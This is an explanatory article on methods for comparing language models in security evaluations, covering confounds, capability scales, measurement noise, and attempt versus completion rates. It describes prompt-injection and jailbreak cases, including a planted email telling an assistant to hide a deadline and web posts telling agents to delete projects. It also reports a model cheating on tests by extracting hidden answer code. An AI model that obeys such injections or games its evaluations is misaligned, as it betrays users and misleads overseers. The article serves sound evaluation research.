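# Choosing comparison models in security evaluations so that capability effects can be separated from other factors

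## What security evaluations compare, and what a confound is

A security evaluation of an AI model measures how the model behaves when somebody is trying to misuse or mislead it. Most of the evaluations discussed here concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Evaluators commonly run the same attacks against a dozen or more models and publish a ranking. An obvious question is whether the more capable models resist the attacks better. Capability here means general ability, expressed as a capability score from one benchmark (a standard set of tasks) or several combined.

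Published studies disagree even on whether the relation is positive or negative. One likely reason is that the models in a comparison set, the group that evaluators test together, differ in much besides capability. Different companies trained them and used different safety training, and the models often run with different software and settings.

### The parts of a test

The target model is the model under attack. The attacker may be a person, a program or another language model. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for help building a phishing site. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into the text a model is working on, so that the model follows them against the wishes of the person it works for. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect if the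 attacker plants it in an email, web page or file the model will later read. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

People disagree about where to draw the line between jailbreaking and prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The distinction matters when comparing models because an injected instruction can be harmless in itself, such as marking an email as read, and a model well trained to refuse harmful requests may still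 carry it out.

Many targets are agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. The harness is the software around the model that gives it those tools, manages its context (the text it receives as input) and ends the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

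A judge, which can be a person, a simple program or another language model, then decides whether the attack succeeded. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had performed the harmful action and a language model to score whether its final reply hid that action. Judges make mistakes, and these can skew the results differently for different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second.

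The usual result of a test is an attack success rate (ASR). With one try per attack it is simply

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts.

An ASR depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues collected their data in a public competition with 464 participants and 13 models. They logged 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, an ASR of about 3.2%. But participants could see a model's response before deciding whether to request a verdict, and they requested only 67,634. Dividing the successes by that number instead would give an ASR of nearly 13%.

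Real attackers seldom stop after one try. When the attacker has *k* tries, the ASR is the share of attack goals that the attacker reaches at least once. If each try at a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 98% chance in 392. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. The paper reported an ASR of 89% for its new jailbreak and 31% for an established one, on the same target model. However, it picked the most promising of 392 responses per goal for the new method and used a single response for the established one. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, a set of plain harmful requests with no jailbreak. They repeated each request 50 times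 at a setting that makes responses highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests.

The formula holds for each goal separately, and applying it to a model's average ASR can give wrong answers. If attacks on one model succeed 10% of the time on every goal, and attacks on another always succeed on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, both models have a one-try ASR of 10%. After ten tries, the first model's ASR is 65% and the second's is still 10%, so an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of tries. In the competition, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest one-try ASR of any model, 0.5%, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, has also concluded that testing over several attempts may give more realistic results.

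The tests described so far measure how well a model resists attack, but others measure how well it can attack. The benchmark Cybench, for example, consists of 40 hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string called a flag. A high ASR counts against the target model, whereas a high Cybench score is evidence of skill, so "scored high on security" could mean either. Both kinds of test have the same comparison problem. NIST reports that when CAISI's staff analysed transcripts of Cybench runs, they found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task with the help of an answer it found online, one instance for OpenAI's o3, and none for the other models. Web access contributed to those successes, but a reader who saw only the scores would have attributed them to hacking skill.

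### Two questions about capability

Suppose an evaluator tests twenty models and finds lower ASRs among the more capable ones. This finding is indisputable as a description of those tests, but people usually want one of two further things from it, and the two are easy to confuse.

*Are the more capable models on the market harder to attack?* This is a predictive question about whether a model's capability score helps us guess its attack success rate (ASR), whatever the reason.

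*Would this model be harder to attack if it were more capable and all else stayed the same?* This is a causal question about a version of the model nobody has observed.

Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, make the same distinction in medicine. Changing a factor that predicts an outcome need not improve that outcome. Among patients with heart failure, a previous hospital stay may help predict death, but nobody would propose to save lives by no longer admitting people to hospital.

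Which answer is needed depends on the decision. A company choosing among finished products can use the predictive answer, because it gets each model with its maker's training and filters included and doesn't need to know what makes the model resist attacks. If the company can't test forty candidates, it can use a dependable association between capability and ASR to choose which to test first. A developer deciding whether to pay for dedicated security training or rely on the next, more capable model to fix the problem needs to know the effect of capability itself. So does a regulator judging whether the weakness will shrink on its own as models improve.

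The causal answer is harder to get. Medical researchers can assign a treatment at random, which balances everything else on average, but evaluators cannot randomly assign capability to existing models. They therefore have to make assumptions about which factors influence which others, and Hernán and colleagues stress that nobody can determine from the data alone how accurate the resulting causal estimate is.

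### Confounds and mediators

A confound is a factor that varies along with capability and also affects the security score, so its effect can be mistaken for capability's. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) tested 34 models and found that closed-weight models, which customers can reach only as a service, were generally more secure than open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The paper cautions that closed-weight services typically come with guardrails, which are extra layers of protection around the model, while the open-weight models were tested without them. If the closed models in a comparison set are also the more capable ones, the guardrails' effect will look like an effect of capability. Making a model more capable does not add guardrails, so measuring how capability affects security requires holding the guardrails fixed. The evaluator can put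 every model behind the same guardrails, remove them from every model where the provider allows it, or compare only models that already have the same arrangement.

A mediator is a factor through which capability affects the security score. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that more capable models may resist injection because they follow instructions better and are less likely to confuse their operator's instructions with outside text. They offer this as the likely explanation, but a correlation between capability and security cannot confirm it. If they are right, instruction-following is a mediator. An evaluator who compares only models with equal instruction-following scores would then remove the effect that capability has through it, and may report that capability makes no difference.

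Hernán and colleagues describe a medical example of the same mistake. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birthweight, and low birthweight goes with higher infant mortality. When analysts compare only low-birthweight babies, they find that the babies of smokers die less often than those of nonsmokers, which makes smoking look protective.

Holding too much fixed can shrink an estimated effect, but it can also inflate it or reverse its sign. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows this with simulated data in which more education raises women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total. The estimate rises to 13 points when the analyst holds smoking fixed, because more education reduces smoking. For a hypothetical security example, suppose that ten more points of capability lower ASR by 8 points through better instruction-following, and raise it by 3 points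 because the model carries out complicated injected instructions more competently. The total effect is a 5-point fall, but an evaluator who holds instruction-following fixed sees a 3-point rise.

Somebody might want that second number to learn what capability does apart from instruction-following. Most people are asking a broader question, so an evaluator should usually let mediators vary.

### Six models from two providers

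The following example is invented. Providers A and B, the companies that train the models, each have three models on the market, and every attack success rate (ASR) is for a single attempt.

| Provider | Capability | ASR | ASR on the line through all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30% | 27% |
| A | 50 | 25% | 31% |
| A | 60 | 20% | 35% |
| B | 60 | 50% | 35% |
| B | 70 | 45% | 39% |
| B | 80 | 40% | 43% |

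Within each provider, ASR falls by 5 points for every 10 points of capability. But one straight line fitted to all six models by least squares, the standard method, *rises* by 4 points of ASR for every 10 points of capability. To calculate the slope, we multiply each model's distance from the average capability (60) by its distance from the average ASR (35%). The six products are 100, 100, 0, 0, 100 and 100, which add up to 400. The squared distances from the average capability add up to 1,000, so the slope is 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4.

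The reversal comes from the gap between the two companies. Provider B's models are more capable on average (70 against 50) and also easier to attack on average (45% against 25%), so a line through the two averages climbs by a full 10 points per 10. The slope through all six models is a weighted mean of that climb and the fall inside each provider. The weights depend on how much of the spread in capability lies between the providers, here 60%, and how much lies within them, 40%:

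0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4.

This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84% of the men and 78% of the women got in, yet women did better in each of the two faculties, by 97% to 91% in one and 33% to 20% in the other. Women had the lower overall rate because a much larger share of them had applied to the faculty that rejected most applicants. In the six-model example, the provider corresponds to the faculty.

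Both slopes are correct, but they answer different questions. A buyer who knows only the capability of these six models should expect the more capable ones to be easier to attack. Even this buyer would do much better to ask who made them, since at capability 60, 20% of attacks succeed against one provider's model and 50% against the other's. The pooled line would mislead a customer of provider A who wants to move from its smallest model to its largest, because it predicts that attack success will rise by 8 points when it actually falls by 10. The provider is a confound for the causal question, so the slope with the provider held fixed is the better guide. That slope is reliable only if nothing else important changes from one of a provider's models to the next. If provider A had given its largest model extra security training, the training would account for part of the fall.

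It is unclear how often this happens among real models. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables showed a complete reversal. Reversals are probably more likely in lists of AI models than in random tables, because a few companies each contribute a cluster of similar models. A confound can also badly distort a slope without changing its sign. Careful reading doesn't offer much protection. In experiments that Kievit and colleagues describe, people correctly identified every fact they needed to recognize a reversal and still drew their conclusion from the pooled figures.

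The same six models can also be used to study how much the choice of provider matters for security. Provider B's average ASR is 20 points higher than provider A's, but at equal capability the gap is 30 points. The gaps differ because provider B trains more capable models, and its 20-point lead in capability lowers its ASR by 10 points. Capability is therefore a mediator for this question, and someone who wants the provider's whole effect should report the 20-point gap, without controlling for capability.

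## Choosing a measure of capability

The six models in the last example each came with a capability score. Real models don't, so an evaluator has to choose a scale, and the choice can change the answer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often chat models withstood an automated jailbreak. The more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.43 when benchmark scores stood for capability, but only −0.23 when training compute did. (They had compute estimates for 21 of their 26 models, so the two figures rest on slightly different sets.)

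### Size, compute, date and price

The number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, is easy to find for open-weight models and tracks capability well within one family. Ren and colleagues gave each chat model a capability score based on twelve benchmarks. Across the eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-1.5, the score rises from −7.56 for the model with half a billion parameters to 2.46 for the one with 110 billion, with only the 32 and 72 billion models out of order. Parameter count is unreliable for comparing models from different families. Meta's Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, while a Qwen-1.5 model nine times its size scored 0.76.

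Parameter count is also harder to use for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count largely determines how much compute it takes to run. If a model has 200 billion parameters in total and 20 billion active ones, we can't tell from either number which ordinary model to compare it with. Companies that sell closed-weight models often don't publish either count.

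Training compute, the total arithmetic done in training, also reflects how much data a model learned from. Ren and colleagues estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Compute and capability had a rank correlation of 0.965 among their base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. However, those models were all released within about a year of one another, and over longer periods the same compute produces more capable models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold per year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with a thirty-sixth of its compute.

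Compute also understates the capability of distilled models, which are small models trained on the outputs of a larger one, because it doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. Compute is the right measure for questions about scaling itself, such as whether bigger training runs will make models safer.

Release date is available for every model and suits questions about how the market is changing, but it is a poor stand-in for capability in causal questions. Ho and colleagues find that the most capable models improve by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. But providers also release small models alongside large ones, and models built for different purposes, so a newer model is not always more capable. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 after o1-mini, yet GPT-4.5 scores lower (2.09 against 2.16). A later model may also have newer safety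 training, and its provider may have had more time to train it against known attacks.

Price tier is a similarly limited measure of capability. Within one provider's range, it usually ranks the models correctly, and a buyer knows it before running any tests. Between providers, price also reflects profit margins, hardware and competition, and a company can halve a price without changing the model.

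### Single benchmarks and benign utility

Benchmarks measure capability more directly. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a broader exam. Each benchmark scores every model on the same questions, and other researchers can repeat the measurement. Either may be enough for an evaluator with a small budget who wants to compare models of one family.

Providers train for different strengths, which complicates comparisons between model families. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence of specialisation, but it matters here because the Claude models were also among the hardest to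 attack in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. An evaluator who measured capability by coding would place Claude higher than one who used images. The first evaluator would probably find a stronger link between capability and security in the same attack data, but part of that link would come from differences between providers.

A single benchmark also predicts performance on other tasks less reliably than a combined score does. Ho and colleagues tried to predict models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can handle. Their combined capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and GPQA Diamond for 75%. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and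 a close fit is easy to get with so few.

Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks a model completes when nobody is attacking it. It comes from the security test itself, so the evaluator has it for every model, with the same harness and settings, and it covers the skills the test requires. This makes it a good check on whether a model can do the work at all.

The score on ordinary tasks is weaker as a general scale of capability. If the tasks are easy, most models may score close to 100%. Security training can also lower the score, since a model that has learned to distrust the contents of emails may ignore a legitimate request in one. The evaluator would then mistake caution for low capability, and low capability would appear to protect models against attacks.

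### A score from many benchmarks

Ren and colleagues combined benchmarks to find out which safety tests mostly track general capability. If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can present an ordinary upgrade as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The method starts with a benchmark matrix *B*, a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used twelve benchmarks, including MMLU (the predecessor of MMLU-Pro) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They analysed 26 chat models and 27 base models separately.

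They then standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a benchmark with scores from 10% to 90% would count for more than one with scores from 70% to 85%.

The third step, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The weights, whose squares must add up to 1, form the first principal component, and a model's capability score is its weighted sum:

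score = *w*₁ × (benchmark 1) + *w*₂ × (benchmark 2) + … + *w*₁₂ × (benchmark 12).

Because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, the result behaves much like an average. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% in the base models'. If all pairs of benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the weights would be equal and the component's share of the variance would be (1 + 11*r*) ÷ 12. The mean correlation between capability benchmarks for chat models in the paper is 0.675, which gives a share of 70.2%. The observed 70.8% is therefore about what one would expect from benchmarks that correlate fairly well but far from perfectly. The rest of the variance is a mixture of noise and real differences in skill.

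Finally, Ren and colleagues computed a Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety score. This correlates the models' ranks on the two measures, so only the order of the models matters. They oriented all safety scores so that higher meant safer, which for jailbreaks is the share of attacks that fail. A negative number in the following table therefore means that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

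| Test | Chat models, capability | Base models, capability | Chat models, compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions chosen to fool older models (ANLI) | 0.815 | 0.745 | 0.861 |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | −0.182 | −0.655 | – |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.314 | −0.792 | −0.152 |
| Jailbreaks written by a language model (TAP) | −0.428 | −0.787 | −0.225 |
| Computed strings added to a request (GCG) | −0.284 | −0.615 | −0.092 |
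| Prompt injection (from CyberSecEval 2) | −0.186 | −0.168 | – |

The word "robustness" evidently covers very different properties. ANLI behaves like another capability benchmark, whereas scores on the jailbreak tests tend to fall as capability rises. Vision models showed the same split. Their accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.979 with ordinary accuracy, while their resistance to images altered by an attacker had a correlation of −0.418.

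For chat models, the jailbreak results are weak evidence of any relation to capability. With 26 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the result for TAP does. The models also aren't independent, since eight of them are different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

The pattern is much stronger in base models, although the paper says its findings generally change little for them. One plausible reason is that base models have had little or no training to refuse, so an attack succeeds whenever the model can write a competent answer. In chat models, differences in refusal training between providers could obscure the pattern.

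These results cover open-weight models from 2023 and early 2024. Ren and colleagues left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons, and when they scored GPT-4o separately, it scored clearly higher than all the others. Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 newer models, used GPQA Diamond to measure capability, and found a weak and statistically insignificant relation in the opposite direction. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two studies used different attacks, models and capability measures.

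The method also can't show why a safety score rises with capability. Ren and colleagues read a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark is actually measuring capability. It could also mean that capability makes models safer, which is the effect many evaluators are looking for.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis in this form needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Evaluators stop using a benchmark once most models do well on it, so old and new models often have few tests in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, can still compare them, using a method from educational testing for pupils who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues developed the approach in a paper using 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* now lists 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its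 researchers are co-authors, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone.

The index assumes that a model with capability *C* will, on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*, achieve a score of about

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

When a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available results. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

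Percentage points on different benchmarks are not interchangeable, as an example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability therefore raises the score more than twice as much on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

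Epoch AI fixes the scale of its capability index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and publishes a 90% interval for every other model. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI updates the index as new results arrive, so an evaluator should record the date of the index scores used.

The ECI is usually the best ready-made scale for general-purpose models from several providers. It is less useful for a capability ladder, a series of models from one family, because it may not include the smaller models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that coverage of smaller models is patchier. An evaluator who needs those models will have to run a few benchmarks on every model in the ladder.

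A single number also does not capture the specialisation described above. Ho and colleagues report that another analysis of almost the same data found two main components. One was general capability, and the other was "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models. ECI users should check whether the result also holds on a benchmark with a different profile.

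Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI that includes cybersecurity benchmarks left out of the general index. The general index is the better choice for testing whether more generally capable models are also better at hacking, because comparing hacking scores with an index that already contains hacking tests would guarantee some correlation.

### Noise and narrow ranges

Even on a well-chosen scale, chance errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. The classical formula for this attenuation is

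observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2).

A score's reliability is the share of its variance between models that reflects real differences rather than chance. If the true correlation between capability and attack success rate (ASR) is −0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for capability and 0.7 for ASR, the observed correlation will on average be −0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.7), or about −0.45. Capability would then seem to account for 20% of the variance in ASR instead of 36%.

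Security scores can be noisy because the same attack does not always have the same result. Dziemian and colleagues reran some successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. To estimate the reliability of an attack success rate (ASR), an evaluator can randomly split the attacks into two halves, calculate each model's ASR on both, and correlate the two sets of rates. If that correlation is *h*, the reliability of the whole test is 2*h* ÷ (1 + *h*), so halves that correlate at 0.54 imply a reliability of 0.70. Doubling the number of similar attacks would raise it to 0.82 and bring the observed correlation to about −0.49.

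The formula applies strictly to ordinary correlations and only roughly to rank correlations. It also assumes that the errors are random. If a judge raises more false alarms on some models than on others, its errors are systematic and can either strengthen or weaken a correlation.

A comparison set with a narrow range of capability has a similar effect. If the spread of capability, measured by its standard deviation, shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, a correlation *r* becomes

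*r* × *u* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²),

provided that the relation is a straight line with equal scatter along its length. With half the spread, −0.6 turns into −0.35. Nothing about the effect of capability has changed, but there is less variation in capability to set against everything else that affects ASR. Reliability suffers too. If the noise stays the same while the real differences halve, a capability score's reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

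Evaluators often compare models within a narrow range of capability because they like to test the newest and best ones. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 were 1.25 units apart. A study of ten leading models could easily miss a relation between capability and security results that is obvious over the wider range. Adding older and weaker models widens the range but also introduces differences in age and training.

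Sometimes models differ in capability but the test cannot detect it. Ho and colleagues expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, despite a clear gap in ability. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in designing tests with a fixed number of questions. Questions of similar difficulty separate models well within a narrow range of ability, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range with more noise. Security tests have the same problem when almost every attack fails against every model, because no measure of capability will then correlate strongly with the result. It is worth plotting both scores before interpreting a correlation near zero.

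### Scores from a different configuration

A capability score describes a model run with particular settings. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this off. Dziemian and colleagues took most of their GPQA Diamond scores from Epoch AI, but ran most of the 13 models with reasoning off. If a published score came from a run with reasoning on, it describes a more capable system than the one that participants attacked.

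Suppose reasoning raises a model's score from 65% to 85%. An evaluator who pairs the 85% with an ASR measured without reasoning places the model 20 points too high on the capability axis. This error would do little harm if it affected every model equally. In the competition, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept reasoning on, so a mismatch could have affected only the other models. Such an uneven error can raise or lower the correlation, and the attenuation formula won't correct it.

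Reasoning is only one of the settings that affect scores. Ho and colleagues warn that scores also depend heavily on the prompt, the surrounding software and the amount of computation used to answer, and that the results they collected from outside sources generally don't use the same software for different models. The most reliable fix is to run at least one capability benchmark with exactly the settings used in the attacks. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can look for published scores with matching settings and list the two sets of settings side by side.

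### When the newest model has no clear position

The most capable model in a set can be the hardest to place on a capability scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

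METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the size of this measurement problem may also depend on the test.

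The scoring rule also affects the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a time horizon of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. By Ho and colleagues' formula for relating time horizons to capability, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 0.86 units, or a year and a half of progress at the frontier. The conversion is rough because they fitted the formula to older models with much shorter horizons. METR doubts that the model is far ahead of its rivals, given the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

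A model at the far end of the scale has more influence on a fitted line than one in the middle. Instead of picking one of these numbers, an evaluator would do better to repeat the analysis with the model at each plausible position, and once without it. If the relation between capability and ASR appears in only one of those versions, it depends on how METR's staff classify cheating.

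## Whether an attack fails through inability or resistance

Measuring capability carefully doesn't stop it from affecting the security score. Suppose an injected instruction tells an agent to create an access key for a software project and send it to a stranger. The attack fails if the agent ignores the instruction, but also if it tries to obey and can't find the right settings page. Both failures lower the attack success rate, although the agent resisted only in the first case.

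### Following and finishing

For a single try, we can write ASR as a product of two probabilities:

ASR = P(follow) × P(finish | follow).

The first is the attempt rate, the share of injections that the model starts to follow. The second is the completion rate, the share of those attempts in which the model reaches the attacker's goal. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Attempt rate | Completion rate | ASR |
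|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Strong | 20% | 90% | 18% |

The strong model follows 20% of injections and the weak one follows 60%, but attacks on the strong model succeed slightly more often (18% compared with 15%) because it completes 90% of the injected tasks it attempts, while the weak model completes 25%. To separate the two effects, we multiply the difference in each rate by the average of the other. The strong model's lower attempt rate reduces attack success by 40 × 0.575 = 23 percentage points, and its higher completion rate increases it by 65 × 0.40 = 26 points, for a net increase of 3 points.

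Capability affects risk partly through the completion rate, so attack success rate (ASR) is the right measure of capability's whole effect on risk. Attempt rates are the right comparison for the narrower question of whether capability helps models reject injections.

### Why ASR can rise and then fall

If the attempt rate falls with capability while the completion rate rises, ASR can peak in the middle of the scale, as it does for these five invented models:

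| Capability | Attempt rate | Completion rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 40 | 65% | 30% | 19.5% |
| 50 | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 60 | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| 70 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

Attack success rate (ASR) rises whenever the completion rate grows by a larger factor than the attempt rate shrinks. This happens easily among weak models, whose completion rate can increase several times over. Among the most capable models, the completion rate is already close to 100%, so any fall in the attempt rate lowers ASR.

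Attack success rate (ASR) rises with capability across the three weakest models and falls across the three strongest. An evaluator who tested only one of these groups would therefore conclude that capability makes models easier to attack, or harder, depending on the group. Across all five models, the correlation between capability and ASR is only about 0.2. The capability level at which ASR peaks also depends on how difficult the attacker's goal is. If the goal takes a single click, even the weakest model can complete it, and ASR falls across the whole capability range.

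### Partial and complete attacks on web agents

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures both whether an attack diverts an agent from the user's task and whether the attacker's goal is achieved. The benchmark runs on working copies of two websites, the programming platform GitLab and a forum like Reddit. The user makes a simple request, such as commenting on an issue, and a planted post contains instructions to do something harmful first, such as deleting the project. Combining 21 attacker goals with two user requests and two styles of injection gives 84 tests. A language model judges whether the agent was diverted, and a program checks the state of the website to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

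The table shows results without a defensive warning in the prompt. The last column divides complete attacks by attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Complete attacks | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 84 | 1 | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 of 84 | 2 | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 of 84 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 84 | 5 | 10% |
| o1, instructions in the developer message | 49 of 84 | 13 | 27% |
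| o1, instructions in the system message | 72 of 84 | 14 | 19% |

Attacks often diverted these agents but seldom reached their goal, a pattern Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". The two rows for OpenAI's o1 differ only in where the testers put the instructions about the agent's tools. Moving them cut attempts by almost a third but complete attacks only from 14 to 13, so an evaluator who counted only complete attacks would have concluded that the position hardly matters.

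GPT-4o-mini is an even clearer case. Evtimov and colleagues also ran it in a second harness, designed to give text from web pages the lowest priority. Complete attacks fell from two to none, but probably only because the agent had become worse at using websites. Attempts rose from 29 to 45, and the share of user requests that the agent fulfilled while under attack fell from 75% to 30%.

The completion rate of an attack depends on whether the model resists partway through, as well as on whether it is able to finish. Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that its first step after reading the injection served the attacker in nearly half the cases. After that it often got confused, but sometimes it went back to the user's task.

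An attack's success also depends on the attacker's skill. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a system that writes injections and revises them after watching the agent fail. Its attacks succeeded end to end in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's fixed templates. The comparison favours MUZZLE because it covers only goals for which the system had already found a working attack. Still, it suggests that some agents fail to complete an attack because the attacker gave them poor instructions.

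WASP's models are also old, and they ran in three different harnesses. According to *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), the original attacks no longer succeed against recent models. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) more recently compared eight models in a single harness, recording how often an agent clicked on a planted button or link and how often the attacker's goal was in place at the end (ASR). With instructions hidden in ordinary page content, the results for two GLM models resemble the worked example. GLM-4.6V-Flash clicked in 69.2% of runs and had an ASR of 15.4%. The newer GLM-5V-Turbo clicked slightly less often, in 63.0% of runs, but had an ASR of 29.6%.

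Clicking on an injection is an imperfect sign that a model is following it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never clicked on this type of injection but had an ASR of 2.2%, so an attack can succeed without a click. A low ASR after many clicks can also reflect resistance rather than inability. When the injection came in a pop-up window, GPT-4o clicked in 83.3% of runs and had an ASR of 42.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked in 75.8% and had an ASR of 14.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the newer and generally more capable model, so it more likely abandoned the attacker's task than failed at it.

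### Better output and more successful attacks

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, plotted attack success rate (ASR) against the quality of models' work and found that ASR tended to rise with quality. They built teams of agents for jobs such as planning trips, writing financial articles and programming. One agent in each team secretly tried to manipulate the others into one of 238 harmful actions, such as buying something without the user's permission. A language model rated the quality of the teams' plans, articles and code. ASR was 67.6% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 81.7% for the one with 70 billion.

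One explanation is that a team that coordinates well enough to book a good trip can also complete a harmful purchase. Nöther and colleagues counted only completed actions, so their results don't show whether the better models also started harmful actions more often.

The same model also played both the manipulator and its targets. A more capable model therefore faced a more capable attacker, which could raise ASR by itself. Two further experiments replaced the manipulator with a fixed instruction to the agents to ignore their previous instructions. The gap between the two Llama models shrank only from 14 points to 12 when this instruction came in the user's message, but it was 3 points when the instruction came through a corrupted tool. So a stronger attacker can't account for the whole gap in the user-message case, though the size of the gap depends on the type of attack. The reasoning model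 Qwen3 had the lowest overall ASR of the eight models, 40.1%, so better reasoning doesn't always bring more successful attacks.

### Models that drop the untrusted text

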